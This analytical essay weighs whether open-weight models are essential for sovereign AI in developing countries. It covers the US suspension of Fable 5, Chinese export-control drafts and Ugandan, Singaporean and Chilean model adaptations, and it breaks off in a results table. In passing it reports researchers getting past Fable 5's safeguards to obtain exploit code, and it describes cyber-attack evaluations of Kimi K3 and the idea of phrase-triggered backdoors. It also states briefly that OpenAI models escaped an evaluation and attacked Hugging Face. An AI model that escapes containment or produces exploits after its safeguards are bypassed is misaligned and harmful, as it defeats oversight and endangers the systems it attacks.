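# Are open-weight models essential for sovereign AI and the Global South?

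## The claim, its terms and who makes it

Open-weight models are artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone may download, run on their own machines and modify, within the terms of a licence. By contrast, the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, stay on servers that the company or a partner runs, and customers use them over the internet. Some executives of AI and chip companies and some commentators in developing countries argue that a country that only rents access to models depends on a few foreign firms, and that downloadable models are the remedy. In its strong form, the claim is that open-weight models are essential for sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build, run and govern AI on its own terms. Some advocates make this claim mainly on behalf of the Global South, a loose political label for the developing countries of Africa,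 Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

### The claim in its speakers' words

Imran Khalid, a columnist in Karachi, made the case for open-weight models directly in the Mail & Guardian's *The Global South’s new AI architects* (2026). He wrote that a service "cannot be the foundation for national infrastructure" if a change in another country's export laws can disable it remotely. A university in Brazil or a financial institution in South Africa can instead run a downloaded model on its own servers: "Once downloaded, the technology is theirs." Khalid was recommending Chinese models in particular, but he did not discuss what depending on Chinese developers might involve.

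Ousmane Diallo, in *The Open-Source Path to Digital Sovereignty* (2026), gave an economic reason. Chip factories and national data centres cost billions, whereas open-source technology "requires the least capital investment and faces the fewest sanctionable chokepoints". He therefore thought it might be the Global South's most important long-term route to digital sovereignty. His argument covered more than AI models; the first technology he listed was RISC-V, an open design for computer chips.

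In *What Silicon Valley's Open-Weight AI Push Means for India* (2026), the Indian business journalist R. Sridharan argues that India should use foreign open-weight models now, because it cannot wait, and also build its own. He warns that easy downloads from Meta or Nvidia must not lull the country into "indefinite tenancy". In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan instead compares using a closed model to renting and having the weights to owning. Much of the disagreement over sovereignty is about whether a country that downloads a foreign model's weights is more like an owner or a tenant.

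Jensen Huang, who led the chip maker Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, is probably the best-known advocate of sovereign AI, and people often cite him in support of open models. His most quoted remarks on sovereign AI come from the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024, where he told Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), that every country "needs to own the production of their own intelligence". Al Olama asked what he would do as president of a developing nation with a small economy. According to Fireflies' transcript, *Full Interview*, Huang answered that he would first build infrastructure with off-the-shelf computers. He said this was "not that costly" and "not that hard". Then he would turn the nation's language and cultural data into its own large language model, a system trained on text to produce text.

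None of this requires open weights. A government that followed the advice would train and own a model, and could keep it secret. Open models came up about four minutes later, when Huang criticised interests that mystify AI so that others will "rely on them to do it", a remark that Sterling (2024) also reported for Reuters. He contrasted those interests with Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta, and called its release the single most important event of the previous year for AI researchers in the region. Al Olama added Falcon, the UAE's own model, and Huang agreed and added Mistral's. Huang's main point in Dubai was therefore ownership, and he presented open models as a help to local researchers. Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own account of the talk, did not mention open models. Nvidia has since edited that account, changing the headline from "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI"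 to "Every Country Needs AI".

Al Olama, the only government official among these speakers, represents a rich state and spoke more as a supplier than as a customer. He said the UAE concentrates on open-source systems because whatever it develops should be an opportunity for others that cannot develop their own.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for openness in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published in July 2024 alongside the model Llama 3.1. He argued partly from Meta's own dependence on other companies, and Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* traced that argument to his frustration at building on a rival's platform. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his essay of 10 August 2026, he described open source as a force against centralisation and promised that Meta would resume releasing some open models. He also wrote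 that the United States and its allies should lead the open-source ecosystem, and that export controls on chips should continue. The essay does not discuss the sovereignty of developing countries. Its main offer to the rest of the world is a free AI agent that Meta would run for billions of people, who could use it but would not possess it.

Mistral, a Paris company that releases many of its models openly, talks about dependence more than any of the American firms. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in the foreword to its policy playbook that Europe's citizens, businesses and governments had become "increasingly reliant on foreign dominance". In May 2026 he told a French parliamentary inquiry that the next two years would decide whether Europe spends a decade as a customer of American and Chinese suppliers, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*.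 Mistral wrote in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that "every enterprise and country must be in control of the models it uses". The company focuses on Europe, but it added that the same challenge exists everywhere.

### The letter of July 2026

In his first post on X, on 24 July 2026, Huang wrote that open models "enable sovereignty", Fortune (2026) reported. The State of AI quoted more of the post, including "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models." He shared an industry letter in the post, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia had signed.

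The letter is about the United States. It refers to "American sovereignty" and does not mention developing countries. Its signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one from scratch, increase competition, and keep customers from becoming "locked into a single provider". They treated AI development abroad as something to avoid, warning that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

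The reasoning about lock-in partly applies to a ministry in Kampala or Dhaka. An American firm that downloads a model can run it on American chips in an American cloud, under American law. A poorer country that downloads the same model no longer depends on the foreign company that supplied it, but may still depend on others for chips and cloud services. Anyone who cites the letter on behalf of the Global South therefore has to address this remaining dependence themselves.

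Press accounts disagree about who signed the letter because the list grew. The version Nvidia hosted has 25 names, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* correctly reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed at launch. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft's later edition of the letter includes both of them and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Microsoft closed the list after more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

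### Weights, openness and sovereignty

A language model consists of a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic and a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly uses the model to predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Running the finished model is called inference. The computer turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in many successive layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

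Anyone who has the weights, the software and a suitable machine can run the model without asking the developer. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. But running it at a useful speed for many people takes compute, the processing capacity that comes mostly from specialised chips called accelerators or GPUs.

Anyone who has the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning further trains an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples, such as questions and answers about crop diseases. Continued pre-training uses a large body of raw text, often to teach the base model a language it handles badly. A from-scratch model is trained without using an existing model's weights, which takes far more data and compute.

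With a closed model, the customer gets none of this directly. The customer sends queries through an app or a programming interface (API) and can adapt the model only as far as the provider allows. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* places open-weight models on a spectrum between closed models and open-source AI, where the developer discloses the weights, the code that produced them and information about the training data.

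Companies often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Zuckerberg used the term at least 16 times in his August essay, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which users can download and alter, although they do not get everything used to make it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had objected in 2023 that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted how people could use it. If a government has only the weights, its engineers can run and adapt a model, but they cannot rebuild it or check what the developer trained it on.

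The distinction between holding weights and having *open* weights is often overlooked. A state that trains its own model holds the weights even if it never publishes them, and a state could in principle negotiate a private copy from a closed developer. Both routes give whatever protection comes from possessing the weights. Open weights give the same protection without requiring a country to train a model or negotiate with anyone, provided the licence permits its intended use.

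In its narrow sense, "sovereign AI" means that data and processing stay within a country or region. Mistral sells this to customers who want their inference to run in Europe, with limited exceptions for subcontractors, but describes control over where AI runs as "only one part of AI sovereignty". The broad sense also covers the model, the compute and the rules. According to the summary in Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri define it as the desire of nations to develop, deploy and govern AI on their own terms. They add that many countries would rather shape their own definition than accept Washington's. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly describes countries seeking control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within their borders.

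The definition of sovereignty can determine whether open weights are essential. In the narrow sense, a closed model in a local data centre already counts as sovereign, so open weights are not essential. If sovereignty means making every component at home, a downloaded model on imported chips does not qualify, and almost no country would meet that standard. The claim is interesting only between these two definitions, where a country wants enough control that no single foreign decision can take its AI away.

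### What the speakers stand to gain

Most of the companies making this case have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia sells chips and would have more buyers if more countries ran their own models; The Circuit's *Jensen Huang* (2024) described the Dubai appearance as "a strong sales pitch". Meta competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and, as Sridharan pointed out, gains when proprietary models lose ground. Mistral competes with the same companies and sells European hosting and multi-year access to compute. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an AI developer that signed the July letter. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the opposite position.

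Google and OpenAI also signed the letter, though they sell mostly closed models. Signing required little of them, because the signatories asked governments not to restrict open weights but did not commit to releasing any themselves.

A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to check their facts, but it does not refute their argument. Whether a foreign supplier can cut off a hospital's AI service does not depend on who profits from pointing it out. The most suspicion should fall on statements that the listener must take on trust from the seller, such as Huang's assurance that AI infrastructure is not that costly. Sterling noted that Huang also said nothing that day about American restrictions on exports of some of Nvidia's chips, although the company was then seeking licences to supply customers in the Middle East. Mistral's insistence that open models are inseparable from compute counts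 against the simplest version of the claim, so it is more credible than a plain endorsement would be, but Mistral also sells compute.

### Four premises and three meanings of "essential"

Stripped of its speakers, the argument has four premises:

1. A country that relies on a foreign-run model can be cut off, overcharged or ignored.
2. Holding the weights removes that exposure.
3. Builders in poorer countries can in practice adapt and run such models.
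4. No other route does as well.

The three harms in premise 1 need different evidence. For being cut off, Sridharan cites a case from June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off two models for users outside the United States. For overcharging, which depends on market power, Kostanyan cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' API use in production. A country is ignored when providers have no commercial reason to serve its language or needs, and this can happen even while its access works.

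Khalid ("theirs") and Sridharan ("tenancy") disagree on premise 2. A copy on a local disk may be beyond its developer's control, but the developer still decides whether to release the next version. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* raises a related objection for Europe, that uncritically adopting Chinese open-weight models replaces one dependency with another. Premise 3 is a factual claim about engineers, data and money, and Khalid offers Ugandan and Malaysian models as evidence for it. The advocates discuss premise 4 the least, although the claim that open-weight models are "essential" depends on it.

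"Essential" can mean at least three things. It can mean that open weights are *necessary*, so no country can have sovereign AI without them. A single country that manages it another way would disprove this. It can mean that they are *sufficient*, so a country that has them needs nothing more, which would be false if any serious dependence remained after the country downloaded them. It might also mean that they are *useful but replaceable*, a cheap or quick way to get something that other methods can also provide.

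Premises 1 to 3 support only the claim that open weights are useful. Showing that they are necessary also requires premise 4, while showing that they are sufficient requires a much stronger version of premise 2, in which having the weights removes every important dependence, including the one on the model's provider. Hardly anyone defends the claim of sufficiency when pressed, though "Once downloaded, the technology is theirs" comes close to it.

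Most of the advocates chose weaker words than "essential" for open-weight models. The July letter called a strong open ecosystem essential, but described open-weight models as "an important part" of the foundation. Huang wrote "enable". *Openness in AI development* (2026), written by Franco Giandana Gigena for the digital-rights group Access Now, called openness "a path to long-term independence", which leaves room for other paths. Sridharan did use the phrase "a must", but he was talking about models made in India.

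Whether open-weight models are necessary can also depend on a country's budget. Diallo argues that open technology is what a country can afford when it cannot afford the rest, and an alternative that costs billions is not really an option for such a country. Premise 4 could then be true of Uganda and false of the UAE.

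## What holding the weights protects against

The danger of losing access to a foreign-run model was mostly hypothetical until June 2026, when the United States government provided a real case. That case is the best available test of premise 1.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

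On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

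On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, which Lutnick also confirmed (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, when it returned worldwide, 19 days after the shutdown.

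The episode proves that a government can revoke access to a closed model without notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) pointed out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy, so good relations with Washington did not protect them. Doubts about the order's legality did not help them in time. Mayer Brown noted that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. It also noted that a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the models stayed off while the case was pending.

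A foreign ministry may find the order in which access returned more worrying than the shutdown itself. Everyone lost access to the models at the same time, but a set of American organisations got Mythos back first.

The case does not show that a country can lose all its AI overnight. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, according to Greenberg Traurig's client alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly any hospital or tax office could have built a service around it. The directive also treated all foreign nationals alike. It is reasonable to fear a long cut-off aimed at one developing country, but that would be a different event.

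The service returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained and which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. Customers of a closed model have to accept such changes, while an organisation that holds the weights can keep the same model for as long as it likes.

### An existing copy and future supply

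Nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch off a model that a ministry in Kampala has downloaded and runs on its own machines. The June directive would not have affected a model run this way. Premise 2 is true to that extent, and it remains true even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind about openness.

A copy of a model's weights does not improve unless its holder trains it further. A two-year-old model may be good enough for translating health leaflets, but old models are less suited to cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that within eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. A defender with an old copy would face attackers using newer models. A country that needs up-to-date models therefore depends on future releases as well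 as on the copy it has, and both companies and governments can stop those releases.

A company's policy can change quickly. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed, then in August released Muse Glimmer and promised more open models. The promise of later models can help with planning, but nobody can run a model before it is released.

Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight families, has also withheld the weights of some of its best models. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its own cloud, and that its rival Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk attributed these decisions to money, because Chinese developers have far less investment than American ones and free downloads do not pay for large computing clusters. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its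 flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

ChinaTalk expected the remaining open releases to fall somewhat short of the Chinese frontier. That was too pessimistic about Moonshot, a Beijing company that released its strongest model, Kimi K3, in July and published the weights soon afterwards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access even when other companies host K3. Letting others host the model also spreads Moonshot's influence while it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself, partly because of American chip controls. Moonshot would have one less reason to publish its weights if it had plenty of chips.

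### Washington and Beijing

In July 2026, parts of the Trump administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to the trade site PPC Land. The idea that drew the most attention was to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the industry's defense of open weights to the arrival of Kimi K3. Such a ban would not apply to a university in Brazil, but American clouds and download sites might stop carrying the models, making them harder to obtain and run.

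China has gone further, at least in its proposals. OODA Loop reported that during the summer the commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) whether to limit foreign downloads of model weights while still letting overseas customers use the models as a service. On 16 October the government published a draft revision of its catalogue of controlled technologies. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Exporters could still send restricted technologies abroad if they complied with the rules.

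The draft would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order in June did almost the reverse, cutting off people who were using a model remotely. A government that switches from American APIs to Chinese weights escapes controls on remote access but becomes exposed to controls on overseas deployment.

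The ministry also said that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would fall outside the controls, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The exemption protects models already released, but the mention of licensing suggests that some new open releases would need permission.

One of the draft's tests for weights is size, with a threshold of two trillion parameters (another word for weights). Kimi K3 exceeds it, with 2.8 trillion according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), or 2.7 trillion according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek V4 is below it, at 1.6 trillion. Since K3's weights are already public, the exemption should cover them, and the size test would matter mainly for its successors. A DeepSeek model just over a quarter larger than V4 would also exceed the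 threshold. Because the threshold would apply to the largest new models, a country content with smaller ones would have less to fear from it.

Since 16 October, exporters have had to register certain overseas technology transfers. This is an interim measure until final rules follow the consultation, which closed on 15 November. The draft did not immediately halt releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download within days, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

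In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued in August that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, but had not decided how to balance openness against control. He noted that Xi Jinping also called for "security and controllability" in his July speech, which many people read as an endorsement of open source. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke read the October draft in much the same way, as Beijing making clear that it could shut off the supply without doing so.

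### Where researchers' dependence has gone

If open weights let people avoid depending on one supplier, that should be visible in which models they use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) looked for this in science by searching about 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Trained classifiers then separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, leaving 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier that judged use was right about 89% of the time in testing.

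Papers that used a single model family are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose one. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT family accounted for 80.9% of these papers. By 2026 its share had fallen to 44.2%, and the families Dunivin classed as open-weight had reached 44.0%. Qwen alone accounted for 22.0%, compared with 8.6% for Meta's Llama and 0.8% for Mistral. Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight use.

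Dependence on one American company has fallen sharply, and much of it has moved to Chinese developers, especially Alibaba. But a large part of that shift happened inside China. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of the 2026 papers with Chinese institutional affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The second group used non-Chinese open-weight models about twice as often (18.5%). Researchers outside China now have several suppliers, not just Alibaba in place of OpenAI, and can move to another if one stops releasing models.

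The study has limits as evidence about sovereignty. Scientists can change models between papers more easily than a ministry can replace a working system. Dunivin also counted model families, so a paper that used Qwen through Alibaba's API would count as open-weight use even though the researchers never held a copy.

### What the holder may not know

Holding a copy of a model's weights does not by itself give the holder the legal right to use them. Moonshot, for example, published K3's weights under a custom licence, according to the trade site TechInformed. A developer cannot enforce such terms remotely on a ministry's server, but it can sue, and a bank or hospital will usually want its lawyers to approve a licence before building on a model. A permissive licence is therefore part of the protection, and a government should keep a record of the terms that came with the version it downloaded.

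Undisclosed training data is a harder problem. A health ministry in Dhaka that downloads a model cannot look up whether it was trained on reliable medical texts in Bengali, so the ministry has to test the model's answers.

Hosting a model locally does not remove behaviour its developer trained into it. Webster notes that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline" built in at release. In principle, a developer could also train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or situation appears, and then to write insecure code or give false answers. Engineers who hold the weights can test for this and retrain the model more freely than customers of a closed model can, but they cannot rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights. This is a reason for caution with any supplier and is not evidence that Alibaba or Moonshot has done it.

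Ordinary unreliability is easier to document. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns in its release notes that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. A ministry that runs the model itself has to set its own limits on those decisions.

### Nobody can recall a dangerous copy

Once a model has been downloaded, its developer cannot withdraw it, which makes it valuable to criminals as well as to ministries. When Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could withdraw the model, train a new filter and apply it to every user within three weeks. It could have done none of this effectively if the weights had been public. Even the July industry letter concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" (Microsoft's edition).

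Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made this objection in a post the company published on 27 July. He said he did not want a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He was concerned about more powerful ones, because guardrails are hard to apply to them, nobody can easily monitor their use, and released weights "cannot be withdrawn". He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that in biology, a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years.

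The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one such model, Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, scored 24%. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

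The evaluators also gave K3 initial access to a simulated company network and asked it to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, so success there does not mean that K3 could break into a well-defended bank. The evaluators concluded that, once inside, K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own.

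These figures probably overstate how far behind an attacker using K3 would be. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The public institutions that open weights are supposed to help often have small, weakly defended networks, so some of the harm from misuse could fall on the countries meant to benefit.

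Defenders of open weights answer that security teams need these capabilities too, and Hugging Face's experience that month is a good example. After an AI-driven intrusion, its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because it contained real attack code. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). No stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

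The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models that had escaped an evaluation the company believed was isolated. Closed weights did not prevent that attack, and Brookings argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure. But closed providers can detect misuse on their own services, as Anthropic did in 2025 when a state-sponsored group used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. Moonshot could not monitor a copy of K3 running on an attacker's computers.

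Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that making biological or chemical weapons takes practical expertise, laboratory access, materials and equipment as well as written information. This is a good reason to doubt that a downloaded model is enough to make a weapon. It is less reassuring about a future model that could supply much of the missing expertise, which is what worries Amodei.

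His testing proposal would affect countries that rely on open weights differently from those that rent access to models. A regulator can order changes to a closed model after release, but it can act effectively on open weights only before they are downloaded. Copies already in Kampala or Dhaka would keep running, and whoever controlled the tests would gain a say over which new models could be released.

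## Local-language models built on open weights and by other routes

A model that nobody can switch off is of little use to a ministry if it cannot write the language citizens speak. Commercial developers tend to start with languages that have many speakers and paying customers, and Uganda alone has about 40 languages. Premise 3 depends partly on whether local teams can adapt downloaded models to the less-supported languages. Premise 4 depends on whether they could do as well by training their own model or paying for access to a closed one.

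### How Sunbird taught a model Ugandan languages

*Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3. The team began by collecting text. The web did not have enough, so they scanned textbooks and out-of-print books, added Bible translations in 28 languages, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, Simba FM. For some languages with very little text, they used a translation model to produce more from English. After removing duplicates and clutter, they had about 750 million characters, roughly the length of 1,500 long books.

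Continued pre-training on this text then took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips for the larger version, which has 32 billion weights. Even at $10 per chip-hour, that run would cost only about $640. Salaries, data collection and failed attempts cost far more. The Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the work.

A model trained only on Acholi text will continue a passage, but it may not answer a question. Sunbird therefore fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 instructions with good answers, most of them translations. The fine-tuned model translated well but made up facts and sometimes repeated the same words over and over. To reduce these faults, the team trained it on pairs of better and worse answers to make the better ones more likely. Some faults remained. For example, when volunteers wrote in Dopadhola, for which there was little text,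 the model sometimes replied in Acholi.

For the evaluation, professional translators translated 100 English sentences on everyday topics such as banking, farming and seeing a doctor into 31 languages. The main measure, chrF, scores a machine translation from 0 to 1 by how closely its character sequences match those in a human translation. The larger Sunflower model averaged 0.435 when translating into English, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.408 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.354. Sunflower had the highest average score across both directions in 24 of the 31 languages. When the team asked ChatGPT in Acholi how to apply for a Ugandan passport, ChatGPT treated it as a question about a distance in kilometres.

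Sunflower did much worse than GPT-4o on general knowledge. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test, it averaged 41.7% in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, compared with 64.8% for GPT-4o. The unadapted Qwen 3 got 28.2%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. A ministry would have been better off with Sunflower for translating leaflets, but might have preferred GPT-4o for answering medical questions in Swahili. Both closed models are now old, and their successors may well translate Ugandan languages better.

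### Five times as many tokens

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from the character sequences that occur most often in a large sample of text. If most of the sample is English, a common English word gets its own token, while a Khmer word may break into single characters or parts of characters.

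This effect can be large. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (AI Singapore, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 needed about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as AI Singapore's earlier vocabulary did. Suppose a health leaflet in Khmer takes 1,000 tokens with the earlier vocabulary and 5,000 with Nemotron's. A model that produces 50 tokens a second would need 20 seconds to write the leaflet with the earlier vocabulary and 100 seconds with Nemotron's. At $2 per million tokens, writing 10,000 leaflets would cost $20 with the earlier vocabulary and $100 with Nemotron's. A model that can handle 128,000 tokens at once could read 128 leaflets together with the earlier vocabulary, but only 25 with Nemotron's.

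AI Singapore nevertheless kept Nemotron's vocabulary because replacing it would have meant changing the parts of the model that convert tokens into numbers and back. It concluded that more training text cannot fully make up for inefficient tokens.

### What governments have built on

The broadest count of such projects is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It covers government-backed projects outside the United States and China that have a stated national purpose. A model project with a disclosed budget needs at least $250,000 of public money to qualify. The Index excludes contracts that mainly buy access to a commercial model, so it cannot show how many governments chose a closed API instead.

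Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, analysed the data to the end of 2025. The Index then had 50 language-model projects, of which 40 disclosed their approach. Nineteen built on an existing open-weight model, 17 trained from scratch and 4 did both. The 23 projects with an existing base had used 36 base models between them, since some used several:

| Base model family | Uses | Share |
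|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral (Mistral) | 7 | 19% |
| Gemma (Google) | 6 | 17% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | 14% |

Most of the remainder was Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Open weights were therefore the more common starting point, but 17 projects managed without them.

These totals are weak evidence about poorer countries. Chavez identified, by name or country, 13 of the 23 projects with an open base, and nine of them are in places the World Bank classes as high-income, such as Saudi Arabia, Denmark and Singapore. Two are in Thailand, one is in Indonesia and one is in Uganda. Of the six from-scratch projects he named, five are European and one is Indian. He chose these projects as examples, not at random, but they suggest that it is mostly rich countries that train models from scratch, with India as the big exception.

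CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that the Index had grown to about 63 model projects by June 2026. Of these, 25 disclosed a base model and 21 were built from scratch. That makes the from-scratch share a third, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts it at about 40%. Ten countries joined the Index in the first half of the year, including Cambodia, Ghana and Nepal. Infrastructure accounted for 80% of all new projects in those months, so many of the newcomers are probably starting with computers rather than models.

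Kazakhstan developed its national model, AlemLLM, jointly with the Chinese company 01.AI, which gave direct technical support and reportedly supplied a proprietary base model. If that report is correct, a middle-income country got a national model through a deal with a closed developer rather than by building on open weights.

### Singapore, Chile and Kenya

SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for South-East Asia, has been built on several base models, including Qwen. For the largest model in version 4.8, AI Singapore continued pre-training Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super on 33.5 billion tokens. This took 32 H200 chips a little under eight days, or about 6,000 chip-hours. The finished model scored 63.4 overall on SEA-HELM, a suite of tests in seven South-East Asian languages, up from 49.3 for Nemotron, with especially large gains in Tamil and Burmese. Even this regional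 team used no dedicated training text in Filipino, one of the region's major languages.

Latam-GPT was a larger collaboration with a less impressive result. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinated about 60 institutions from 15 countries. They continued pre-training the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 300 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* gave the cost as $550,000, paid mostly by a regional development bank and CENIA.

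CENIA released Latam-GPT's weights in June 2026 without any test scores, so Araujo (2026), in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, tested the model against Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had fine-tuned from the same base. On CHOCLO, CENIA's set of about 105,000 questions about Latin American food, places and traditions, Latam-GPT was 1.9 points ahead. On academic questions in Spanish, it was almost 16 points behind. Araujo suspects that the model lost old abilities while learning new material, a common problem known as catastrophic forgetting. He could not confirm this because CENIA had not released the version before fine-tuning.

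| Test | Adapted model | Same base, not adapted locally | Closed model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 31 Ugandan languages (chrF) | Sunflower 32B: 0.40 | Qwen 3 32B: 0.19 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.35 | Akera and colleagues |
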